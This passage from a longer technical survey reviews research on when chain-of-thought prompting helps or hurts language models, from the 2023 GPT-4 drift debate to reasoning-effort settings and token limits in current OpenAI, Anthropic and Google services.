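Chen and colleagues published more responses from the same version, and several fall into that borderline area. For 3529, the model wrote a quotient for every divisor it tried, and most were right. For 4323, which is 3 × 11 × 131, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1441 "with a remainder" and that dividing by 11 gives 393 "with a remainder", although both quotients are exact. It attached the same phrase to all 17 divisors and concluded that 4323 is prime. The model did calculate in this case, but its conclusion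 did not follow from the results.

### Easy and hard composites

In the revised study, Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. Their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, used the same range but tested only products of two primes, and they excluded any number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit.

The exclusion makes a large difference. Of the 16,907 composites in the range, about 67% end in an even digit or a 5, and only 906, about 5%, have no factor below 30. One of these is 9991, which is 97 × 103, so dividing it by small primes will not show that it is composite.

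Together, the two versions of the study roughly show how each model did on the random composites. The composite column below is calculated from the other two and assumes that the results on primes stayed the same in the revision.

| Version, with the chain-of-thought prompt | Primes | Composites (calculated) | All 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
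| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 91.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

A model could classify numbers by their last digit alone, calling those that end in an even digit or a 5 composite and all others prime. It would get every prime right and about 67% of the random composites, or about 84% overall. GPT-4's March version scored 84.0%. This does not prove that it used such a rule, but its high score on the random set is no evidence that it carried out the longer divisions. The same rule would have called all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, and the March version called almost all of them prime.

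The random set measures how often a model is right about a typical number, and GPT-4's March version did well above guessing on it when it wrote out steps. The set without small factors tests whether a model can complete a long series of divisions, which the March version could not do. A model can fail this harder test without guessing about every number. One that divided correctly by every prime up to 29 would recognise about 95% of the random composites and none of the critics'. Narayanan and Kapoor's description, "equally awful", is therefore accurate for their composites but too strong for the task as a whole.

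The choice of composites hardly matters for GPT-4's June version, because it labelled 98.7% of the 1,000 numbers composite.

### What the update changed

Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the finding that GPT-4's June version answered without steps even when the prompt asked for them. They objected to treating the lower score as a loss of capability rather than a change in behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which companies do not repeat for an existing model. Updates come from fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that shapes how the model responds and can bring out a capability or suppress it. An update is therefore likely to change behaviour much more than capability.

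The happy-number results, which Chen and colleagues added after the objection, support part of each side's case. No single fixed answer would score much above a third on that task, so the March version's 83.6% must reflect real calculation. The two versions scored about the same when both answered directly, and the large difference appeared only when the March version wrote out steps and the June version did not. The prompt had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points before the update, and that effect disappeared afterward.

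The comparison used one wording with a request for steps and one without, so it did not establish whether GPT-4's June version could still have counted happy numbers by writing out the steps. To find out, a tester would have had to get the steps another way, for instance by including worked examples in the prompt. The argument about fine-tuning makes it likely that the capability was still there, but that argument is general, and outsiders did not know what OpenAI had changed in this update.

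Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of GPT-4's unedited responses that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. After the researchers removed the extra text, the scores were 52% for March and 70% for June, so the newer version wrote better programs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the July 2023 version of the study did not include this second measurement.

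Chen and colleagues suggested that the changes had a common cause, which was that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Some of their evidence depends on strict scoring. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, but the June version used the brackets and failed only because it capitalised the first letter. Other failures were more substantial. When they asked it to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, its success rate fell by 24 percentage points, although it could still follow each instruction separately.

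### Fixed versions and later updates

On 20 July 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that a new version may do worse on some tasks even when most measures improve. It extended access to the March models from September 2023 to at least June 2024, and said it would not make changes that affect the outputs of a version a developer had selected by its dated name. This gives developers time, but they still have to switch when OpenAI withdraws the old version. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that hearing a capability still exists is little comfort to users whose prompts no longer bring it out.

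Later studies found the same difficulty with newer models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search product whose prompts passed every test on one version of GPT-4. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. These small losses were enough to interrupt the company's automated release process. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual trial, reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the service, though ordinary variation between responses could also explain a single failure.

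An update can turn more correct answers into wrong ones with one prompt than with another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined six families of models that judged whether search results were relevant. Newer versions made some mistakes that older ones had not, and in nearly every family this happened much more often with a detailed rubric in the prompt than with a simpler prompt.

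A prompt change can also affect one version of a model but not the next, as the request for steps did with GPT-4. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus rate research papers for acceptance. Replacing a long set of background instructions with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate to 57% but did not change any of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings.

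## Which tasks gain from written reasoning and which lose

Asking a model to write out its steps can improve its answers to some kinds of questions but make no difference, or do harm, on others. The early experiments mostly used arithmetic and short puzzles, but people later used chain-of-thought prompts for almost everything. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested whether written steps improve nearly all reasoning, as they thought many of their readers believed.

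### A survey of 1,218 comparisons

The researchers began with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. They kept the 516 that mentioned chain-of-thought prompting at least twice, then searched these by hand for experiments that gave one model the same test with and without written steps. They found such experiments in 110 papers, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts, they compared the best one with written steps to the best one without. They excluded systems that call a model several times or give it tools.

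Sprague and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 types. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Average accuracy on these three types was 45.5% without steps and 56.9% with them. On all other types, it was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point difference as a success for the technique, because a fair comparison would give the alternative method the same amount of extra computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

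Several apparent exceptions contained hidden calculation. One test of navigation, for example, depends on counting the steps taken in each direction.

Researchers choose tasks and prompts that interest them, so published experiments are not a random sample. The team therefore ran its own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt. "Soft reasoning" in the table means drawing conclusions from stories and passages, such as murder mysteries or law-school entrance questions.

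| Type of task | Direct answering | With written steps | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

GPQA lowers the gain shown in the mathematics row. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on it with or without written reasoning, about what they would get by guessing among four options. On the other three mathematics sets, the gain averages about 37 points.

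Results within the soft-reasoning row vary widely. Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on the murder mysteries from 70.8% to 87.6%. These mysteries are partly logic problems, because the murderer must have a motive, the means and an opportunity. On a task about assigning people to teams, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 17.2 points, while Microsoft's Phi-3 Small lost 14.4.

Some of the losses may come from missing answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.9% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, when it answered directly and 68.5% when it wrote out steps first. But the scoring program found no answer in 8.6% of the responses with steps, compared with 1.1% of the direct ones. If the program marked those responses wrong, accuracy on the rest was 74.9% with steps and 75.7% without, so most of the loss disappears.

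### The equals sign on MMLU

The gain in the knowledge row comes largely from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 87.5% on MMLU and from 55.0% to 72.1% on MMLU-Pro. Both tests cover many subjects. To find what the improved questions had in common, the researchers split all the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. On the rest, accuracy was almost the same with or without chain-of-thought prompting. Subjects such as business also gained, because their questions often involve calculations about money.

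The equals sign is a rough marker of calculation. It can explain a gain afterwards, but a user can't always check for it before choosing a prompt, because it may appear only in the model's output. For questions without calculation, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when written steps would help.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counted 48 people and Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. To find Kelly's number, a solver has to turn the story into an equation, 1.2 × n = 48, and then solve it to get n = 40. Sprague and colleagues call these stages planning and execution. They separated the two because written steps could help with either.

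The researchers had models write a formal plan for each problem, as a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical statements for logic. The model then answered straight from the plan, worked through it in written steps, or passed it to software that carried it out. For logic, the software was Z3, an automated theorem prover. They compared all three methods with ordinary direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting.

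On many datasets, a plan with no room to work through it gave only a small part of the improvement. Most of the improvement appeared when the model also tracked the calculation in writing, which fits the idea that written steps act as working memory. The software did better still in most cases, even though the researchers marked a mathematics answer wrong whenever the program would not run.

Another test set, GSM8K-Hard, keeps the GSM8K stories but replaces their numbers with larger ones, so the plan stays the same and only the arithmetic gets harder. With written steps, GPT-4o scored 95.8% on the original and 60.3% on the harder version. A model predicts each digit and can get any of them wrong, and one wrong digit spoils the rest of the calculation. Python avoids these errors because it applies the same exact procedure to numbers of any length.

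A calculator helps most when a model sets up the problem correctly but the arithmetic is hard. In 2022, a calculator raised PaLM 540B's GSM8K score by less than two points. The original GSM8K problems use small numbers, and most of the model's errors were in understanding or setting up the problem, which a calculator can't fix.

This kind of software also needs a problem that someone can write in a formal language. One CommonsenseQA item asks where on a river a person could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. There is no agreed system for turning that question into equations, and it contains little to calculate in written steps.

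### Six tasks from psychology

Written reasoning might do no harm on tasks where it doesn't help. To find tasks where it makes models do worse, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, drew on psychology's long study of cases where people do worse after putting their thoughts into words. They chose six of these cases and built much larger versions for models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

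| Task | Direct answering | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Matching a face to one of five photographs | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels for ten vehicles, with exceptions to the obvious rule | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Spotting a contradiction between two sentences | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Choosing a water level so that two tilted glasses pour at the same angle | 38% | 40% |
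| Picking the best of four apartments | 61% | 63% |

(The contradiction row uses the largest of three sets of sentences, and the apartment row averages three levels of difficulty. On the vehicle task, fewer passes are better.)

### A hidden pattern in strings of letters

The letter task uses an artificial grammar, a small network of points with arrows between them and a letter on each arrow. A string fits the grammar if following arrows from the start to the end can spell it. Liu and colleagues generated 100 such networks. For each one, the model saw 15 strings that fit and judged whether 44 new ones fit. Half of the new strings had one letter changed so that they no longer fit, which means guessing would score 50%.

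In one example, the 15 strings include DGBDC, FDQXDC and FDMQUQC, and the question is whether DGBDQC follows the same rules. It does. Every pair of neighbouring letters in it also occurs in the examples: DG, GB and BD in DGBDC, DQ in FDQXDC, and QC in FDMQUQC. This is good evidence that the string fits, though not proof.

Told to reason before judging a new six-letter string, GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings have seven letters. Only six of the 15 do, and five have six letters. The model then listed the letters allowed in each position and found nothing wrong with the new string's letters, but rejected it for lacking a seventh.

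A model that answers at once does not have to state a rule, so it may be able to combine many weak patterns, such as which letters tend to follow which. When it writes out an explanation, it tends to use whatever is easy to state, and a rule about length is far easier to state than a dozen overlapping patterns. Once the false rule is in the text, the model relies on it for everything that follows, much as the model in Lanham and colleagues' experiment followed planted errors. This account fits the example, but it remains a hypothesis because Liu and colleagues did not examine the model's internal states.

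The loss was hard to remove. On a subset of 440 questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly and 62.5% when it reasoned in steps. Having it write five separate lines of reasoning and vote for the best raised the score to 64.6%, and telling it to look for pairs of letters raised it to 68.4%. The loss was smaller for Claude 3 Opus, which fell from 70.7% to 62.7% on the full set, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

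The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is between GPT-4o's direct answers and the answers of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that scored 57.7% on the same subset. The researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared it with a different model. GPT-4o's own drop of 31.5 points is therefore the better measure of the effect of written steps.

### Faces and vehicles

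The face task is based on a 1990 experiment in which people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to identify the robber. Of those who had first written a description of the robber's face, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of those who had not. Liu and colleagues generated 500 sets of faces in which every candidate matched the same description, including eye colour and hair type, so a description could not identify the right one. All six models scored lower when they reasoned step by step, though the difference was not significant for one of them.

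Liu and colleagues also tested candidate faces with different descriptions, which should have made words more useful and the loss smaller. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 61% to 32% with written reasoning. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect is general. It also suggests that the difficulty of describing faces in words is not the whole reason for the loss, and that the model may describe faces inaccurately or compare the wrong details.

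In the vehicle task, the model assigned each of ten vehicles to class A or B, was told whether it was right, and went through the list again, up to 15 times. One feature, such as being used on safaris or driving on glaciers, indicated the right class for 80% of the vehicles. The licence plate identified each vehicle exactly, and all earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so the model only had to look them up. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually had every label right by the second or third pass. When it reasoned step by step, it kept reasoning about climate and stayed at eight out of ten correct.

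GPT-4o did better with written steps on the first pass, when there was nothing to look up and a general rule worked best. Written steps also stopped hurting its performance once the prompt told it to ignore the other features and check for a matching plate. With either prompt, its second pass was then perfect in all 15 trials. GPT-4o could therefore do the task with written steps, but it did not use the right method without being told.

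### Where the human parallel failed

On the other three tasks, the models did not show the consistent losses that psychologists had found in people. In one task, people who explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. With written reasoning, GPT-4o improved by about 40 points on two of the three sets of sentences, perhaps because its training data contained a lot of formal logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had done best without written reasoning, mostly lost a few points.

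In the tilted-glasses task, people do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. The models presumably have no such sense of movement, and written reasoning made no significant difference to any of them. In the original apartment-choice study, people had to remember dozens of statements they had seen only briefly. A model can reread them all and add up the good and bad points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points by doing so. But Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest version because it often gave no answer after its reasoning.

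Liu and colleagues expected written steps to do less harm on these three tasks because of such differences between people and models. They acknowledge that their changes to the tasks may also have removed the human effect. To check whether psychology had led them to larger losses than chance would, they drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. None had as large an average loss as their own 50. The test makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since those 50 comparisons come from only six tasks. Psychology is still a useful place to look for failures, as long as the limits that hinder people also apply to the model.

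### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Sprague and colleagues tested no models trained for long reasoning, and Liu and colleagues tested only o1-preview. Newer models often have a thinking mode that testers can switch on and off, which allows a comparison within one model. (With thinking off, a model may still write some steps in its reply, so the contrast is less sharp than with direct answering.)

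Written reasoning still helps most with math, logic and similar problems. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models assessed responses written by other models. On reasoning items, only the thinking mode was right in 16.58% of cases, and only the non-thinking mode in 1.72%. On routine chat, the figures were 2.66% and 1.82%. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains in which thinking brings little or no benefit, and lists arithmetic, algorithms, formal logic and strategic games among the areas where it usually helps. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, divides tasks in much the same way.

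Whether written reasoning helps with factual questions now seems less clear. Sprague and colleagues saw no overall gain on a test that requires linking several facts. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that switching thinking on raised accuracy for most of the models tested, especially on questions that require linking facts. Part of what changed was how often models answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer more than 58% of questions with thinking off, and gave more false answers with it on.

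Written reasoning still lowers accuracy on some tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with thinking on, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way on four letter-by-letter tasks where its scores were already near the maximum. *BrainBench* (2026) found that thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions where the first answer was right.

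Written reasoning can reduce some kinds of error on a task while increasing others. *IndustryCode* (2026) examined the errors of Doubao-1.6, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, on industrial programming problems. Thinking cut reasoning errors from 11.8% to 0.8%, but confusion about the context rose from 1.9% to 29.2% and misreadings of the problem rose from 15.0% to 30.4%. Cut-off responses explain little of these increases, since they rose only from 1.2% to 1.9%.

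Some weaknesses persist even with written reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much sources swayed three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. Sources with unsound methods had almost no influence, but those with unsound numbers had nearly as much as credible ones, whether thinking was on or off.

Research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, has produced mixed results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links long reasoning to failure and finds that moderate reasoning works best. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that reasoning makes models more robust on these tasks.

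Research on prejudice has followed up on Liu and colleagues' letter task. Tests of implicit bias may measure how readily a model reproduces statistical associations from its training, such as those between social groups and traits. If written reasoning interferes with that kind of pattern-matching, it might also weaken the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found such a reduction in some cases, but its experiments also showed limits to the analogy between implicit bias and learning a hidden grammar.

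## Chat models that reason without being asked

How much it helps to ask a chat model for written steps depends on the task and on whether the model would have written them anyway. Adding "Think step by step" changes little if the model already works through the problem in its reply. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, measured how much the instruction still helps five ordinary chat models and three reasoning models.

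### Eight models and 25 runs per question

The test was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. Both also prescribed a sentence for stating the answer. A third condition added nothing to the question. The researchers ran every question 25 times per condition, for a total of 4,950 responses per model in each condition. They also tried other wordings of the step-by-step request and found negligible differences.

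The table shows how results changed when the prompt asked for steps instead of a direct answer.

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5% | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7% | +10.1% |
| GPT-4o | Gain between 4.4% and 11.7% | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gain between 4.4% and 11.7% | −17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4% (not significant) | Significant fall |
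| o3-mini (reasoning model) | +2.9% | No notable change |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | +3.1% | No notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | −3.3% | −13.1% |

Each figure in the last column matches a whole number of questions out of 198 (10.1% is 20 questions and 17.2% is 34), so these figures are percentage points. The averages presumably are too.

Repeating a question 25 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but the test still has only 198 questions, all on hard science. The gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also seems inconsistent with the results of Sprague and colleagues, who found that 14 models, including this one, scored near the level of guessing on GPQA with or without step-by-step reasoning. Differences in prompts or answer extraction could explain the discrepancy.

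The ordinary chat models took 35% to 600% longer to respond when they wrote out steps, or about 5 to 15 seconds more. Xu and colleagues' timings for GPT-4o on school mathematics are at the top of that range. The reasoning models took only 20% to 80% longer, but this added 10 to 20 seconds because they were already slow.

A reasoning model generally writes hidden reasoning even when the prompt tells it to answer directly. The effects in the last three rows are small because asking for steps adds little to that reasoning, so they don't show that reasoning itself is of little value to these models. Meincke and colleagues call the benefit of asking negligible and doubt that it justifies the extra time.

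### Right more often but less consistently

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest average gain in the study, but the number of questions it always got right fell. A test with two questions, one hard and one easy, shows how both can happen.

| | Direct answering | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hard question | Right in 5 of 25 runs | Right in 20 of 25 runs |
| Easy question | Right in 25 of 25 runs | Right in 24 of 25 runs |
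| Average accuracy | 60% | 88% |
| Questions right in most runs | 1 | 2 |
| Questions right in at least 90% of runs | 1 | 1 |
| Questions right in every run | 1 | 0 |

The model improves greatly on the hard question but still sometimes gets it wrong. It also makes one mistake on the easy question, the only question it had previously answered correctly every time.

Suppose a model gets question i right with probability pᵢ, and its runs are independent. Its expected average accuracy is the mean of the pᵢ. The expected share of questions that it gets right in all 25 runs is the mean of pᵢ²⁵, which is much more sensitive to changes in pᵢ near 1 than to changes elsewhere. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the chance of 25 correct answers from almost zero to only 0.4%, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases that chance from 60% to 78%.

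Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 34 perfect records, which could in principle come from as few as 34 wrong responses out of 4,950, or 0.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did worse than that, because it also lost 7.1 points, or 14 questions, on the 90% measure. That measure allows two errors in 25, so single errors don't fully explain the decline.

Meincke and colleagues attribute the errors on easy questions to greater variability in the answers. This variability probably arises because a service usually picks each token partly at random. A direct answer involves only a few such picks, while a written solution involves hundreds, and an early pick can change the rest of the reasoning. An output limit can also spoil a perfect record by cutting off a response before its answer.

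The best measure depends on the purpose. A person who asks a question once should look at average accuracy. A company that automates routine decisions may prefer a model that never fails on easy cases, even if it fails more often on hard ones. A user who can ask several times and take the most common answer should look at the share of questions the model gets right in most runs. Asking for steps raised that share by 5.6 points for o4-mini.

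### What the prompt is compared with

The first table shows gains over a prompt that forbids reasoning, but few people write such prompts in ordinary use. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about reasoning, most responses included brief reasoning before the answer. Asking for steps had little effect on models that did this.

Let D be a model's accuracy when the prompt demands a direct answer, N its accuracy with no instruction, and S its accuracy when the prompt asks for steps. Then

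S − D = (S − N) + (N − D).

The left-hand side is the gain that most studies report. The first term on the right is what a user gains by adding the request to an ordinary question. The second is what a user loses by forbidding the model to reason. If D is 50%, N is 59% and S is 61%, the request appears to be worth 11 points, but nine of them come from lifting the ban. (These numbers are invented.)

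In 2022 the difference between the effect of written steps and the effect of asking for them hardly mattered. The worked examples without steps that Wei and colleagues put in their prompts led the model to answer at once, as did the closing phrases that Kojima and colleagues used. Sprague and colleagues also compared written steps with direct answering. Such comparisons show how much written steps help a model, but they show how much the request helps only if the model would otherwise answer without steps. A model may also write no steps when asked, as GPT-4 did after its 2023 update.

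The no-instruction condition in the Wharton study is also an imperfect baseline, because it dropped the prescribed answer sentence as well as the request. A model that has to fill in "The correct answer is" may do so immediately, and a scoring program may find answers more easily when every response contains that phrase. The difference between S and N therefore combines the effects of the request and the format.

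Telling an ordinary chat model to give only the answer can make it less accurate than it would be by default, and Meincke and colleagues warn against doing so without a reason. Asking for steps is still useful with older and smaller models that don't reason on their own.

### System prompts that asked for steps

Some chat products already included a request to reason step by step in the system prompt, the instructions that a company or developer places before a conversation, where users didn't see it. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. The one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Willison (2024) quotes it, stated that on mathematics, logic and similar problems Claude "thinks through it step by step before giving its final answer".

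Claude's prompt also had an instruction for counting. Models often miscounted the letters in a word, partly because they process text as tokens that can each cover several letters. According to O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, the instruction told Claude to think step by step when counting words, letters or characters, and to number each one. Numbering writes out each letter separately, with a running count beside it.

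Breunig (2025) compared the prompts of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that the newer prompt had dropped all such short-term fixes. Claude 4 still counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. Breunig concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the behaviour into the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. That is plausible, but one well-known question is weak evidence for it, since a generally stronger model might also have stopped making the mistake.

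Because of these hidden instructions, a model can receive a request for steps that the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the published prompts apply to the website and mobile apps but not to the API, the interface through which developers' programs call the model. In 2024, a logic problem typed into the Claude app therefore reached the model with a request for steps, while the same problem sent through the API with no system prompt reached it without one.

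### Reasoning as a setting

With reasoning models, developers control how much the model reasons through a setting in the request instead of the wording of the prompt. OpenAI calls this setting reasoning effort. Its possible values are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", though a given model may support only some of them. OpenAI suggests "none" for tasks such as voice conversation and classification, where speed matters most, and "xhigh" only where a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

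Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the company's effort setting, which runs from "low" to "max", as soft guidance about how often and how deeply the model should reason. At every level, Claude decides for each request whether to reason. In the same conversation, it may answer a simple factual question immediately and reason at length about a debugging problem.

Google first let developers set a budget in tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts budgets from 128 to 32,768 tokens. With Gemini 3, Google introduced a "thinking level" instead (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). Anthropic's older models also take a token budget, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes as a target that the model may undershoot. For Anthropic's current models, developers choose an effort level instead.

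Named levels are easier to choose but harder to compare, because "medium" has no fixed length in tokens and its meaning can differ between companies or between versions of one company's model. A researcher who wants to report how much a model reasoned has to record the token count of each response as well as the setting.

The advice on choosing a reasoning level largely agrees with the research on which tasks gain from written steps. Google's *Gemini thinking* recommends little reasoning for questions such as where DeepMind was founded and the maximum for AIME problems. More reasoning is not always better, however, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* warns that the right effort depends on the type of task.

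### Models that cannot answer directly

Testers used to be able to get direct answers easily by asking for the answer alone, but reasoning can't be turned off in some current models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 don't produce a reasoning passage unless the developer raises the effort setting from its default of "none". GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 default to "medium". GPT-6.2 Astra returns an error if the effort is set to "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna still accept "none", so the option depends on the model as well as the generation.

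Google also lets developers switch reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several Gemini 3 models have a "minimal" reasoning level, but Google cautions that they may still reason briefly on complex tasks at that level. Gemini 4 models don't support the "minimal" level, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*.

A model may put reasoning steps in its visible reply even with the reasoning passage off, as Google Cloud notes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model with reasoning switched on may also skip it, so a tester who compares "on" with "off" may be comparing two sets of responses that each include some with reasoning and some without.

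The token counts that the services return can help testers tell whether a model has reasoned before replying. In a sample response from Anthropic's documentation, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves about 36 for the visible reply. In a Google Cloud example, the model used 886 reasoning tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, a quadratic that factors easily into (x + 2)². Reasoning token counts exclude steps written in the visible reply, so a tester has to check the reply as well.

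### Hidden reasoning and the output limit

Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, count hidden reasoning toward the output limit and charge for it. Anthropic warns that a limit chosen for a response without reasoning is often too small once the model starts to reason.

When a response reaches the output limit, OpenAI marks it "incomplete" and gives the limit as the reason. Its sample program requests a short script from GPT-6.2 Astra with a limit of 300 tokens, then checks whether the response contains part of an answer or ran out of tokens during reasoning. Google's newer interface also returns "incomplete", instead of the older "MAX_TOKENS", and Google now documents truncated or empty output as a normal result when a model reaches the limit while reasoning.

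| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over reasoning | Effort | Effort | Thinking level |
| Hidden reasoning counts toward the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label on a cut-off response | "incomplete" | "max_tokens" | "incomplete" |
| Advice | Reserve at least 25,000 tokens at first | Raise the limit or lower the effort | Lower the thinking level instead of setting a small limit |

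OpenAI suggests that developers start by allowing 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, then adjust that figure once they know how much the task needs. This is almost a hundred times the 258 tokens that GPT-4o-mini used to work out the total for Peyton's week. OpenAI says reasoning about a single problem can take from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, so 25,000 will not always be enough.

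Google's advice reflects the fact that the thinking level changes how the model reasons, while the output limit only determines when the service stops it. Suppose a model needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 100 for its answer. With a limit of 1,500, the customer pays for 1,500 tokens and gets no answer. If a lower thinking level shortens the reasoning to 900 tokens, the model finishes at 1,000, and the customer pays less and gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one than the longer reasoning would have produced.

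Anthropic suggests that developers look at the cut-off responses and raise the token limit if they needed the reasoning, or lower the effort if the model was overthinking. Judging this requires a sample of completed responses to the same requests, because an unfinished response gives little sign of whether the rest would have helped. Raising the effort without raising the limit can cause more cut-offs, because Claude is more likely to use up all its tokens at "high" and above.

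### What developers now advise about step-by-step prompts

OpenAI's advice has varied with the model. *Reasoning best practices*, its guide for o3, o4-mini and their predecessors, tells developers to avoid chain-of-thought prompts because these models reason internally. It adds that such prompts may not improve performance and can sometimes hinder it. OpenAI now files the guide under its legacy interfaces. The Wharton results are slightly more favourable, with average gains of about three points for o3-mini and o4-mini, but still suggest that the prompts are rarely worthwhile.

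Chain-of-thought prompting is useful again for GPT-5.4 with the effort set to "none", because the reasoning passage is off and the model can only work through steps in its visible reply. OpenAI recommends encouraging the model to "think" or to outline its steps before it answers. Its example asks how much gold it would take to coat the Statue of Liberty in a layer one millimetre thick. The model has to estimate the statue's surface area, multiply by the thickness and convert the volume to a weight. Written steps have helped with this kind of calculation since 2022.

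Users can now influence whether Anthropic's Claude reasons by adding a phrase to their message. "Please think hard before responding" encourages reasoning and "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages it, though the exact wording can matter. The second phrase doesn't work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5, so testers who use it to get direct answers need to check that the model complied.

Anthropic recommends changing the effort level first and then using phrases in the prompt to fine-tune. In a long conversation, however, changing the overall effort level discards the service's stored processing of earlier text, so the service has to repeat that work. In Anthropic's demonstration, switching from "medium" to "low" made the service process 3,546 stored tokens again. Adding a phrase to the latest message keeps the stored processing intact, as does a newer option on some models to change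 the effort for a single message.

Google distinguishes more clearly between asking a model to reason and telling it how. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* suggests starting with a general description of the desired result and adding explicit steps only if the first attempt fails. Such steps contain information about the task that "Think step by step" lacks. Liu and colleagues' vehicle task shows why that information can matter even for a model that is already reasoning, since the instruction to check the licence plates is what helped GPT-4o.

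The guide also recommends outlining the sections of a long report in the prompt, so that the model spends fewer tokens on planning and has more left for the text. For faster replies, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* suggests combining the low thinking level with an instruction such as "think silently". The companies give all this advice without experiments showing how large the effects are. Anthropic tells developers to measure the effects by running a representative sample of requests with and without the added guidance and comparing how often the model reasons, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good the answers are.

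## Prompts that ask for shorter reasoning

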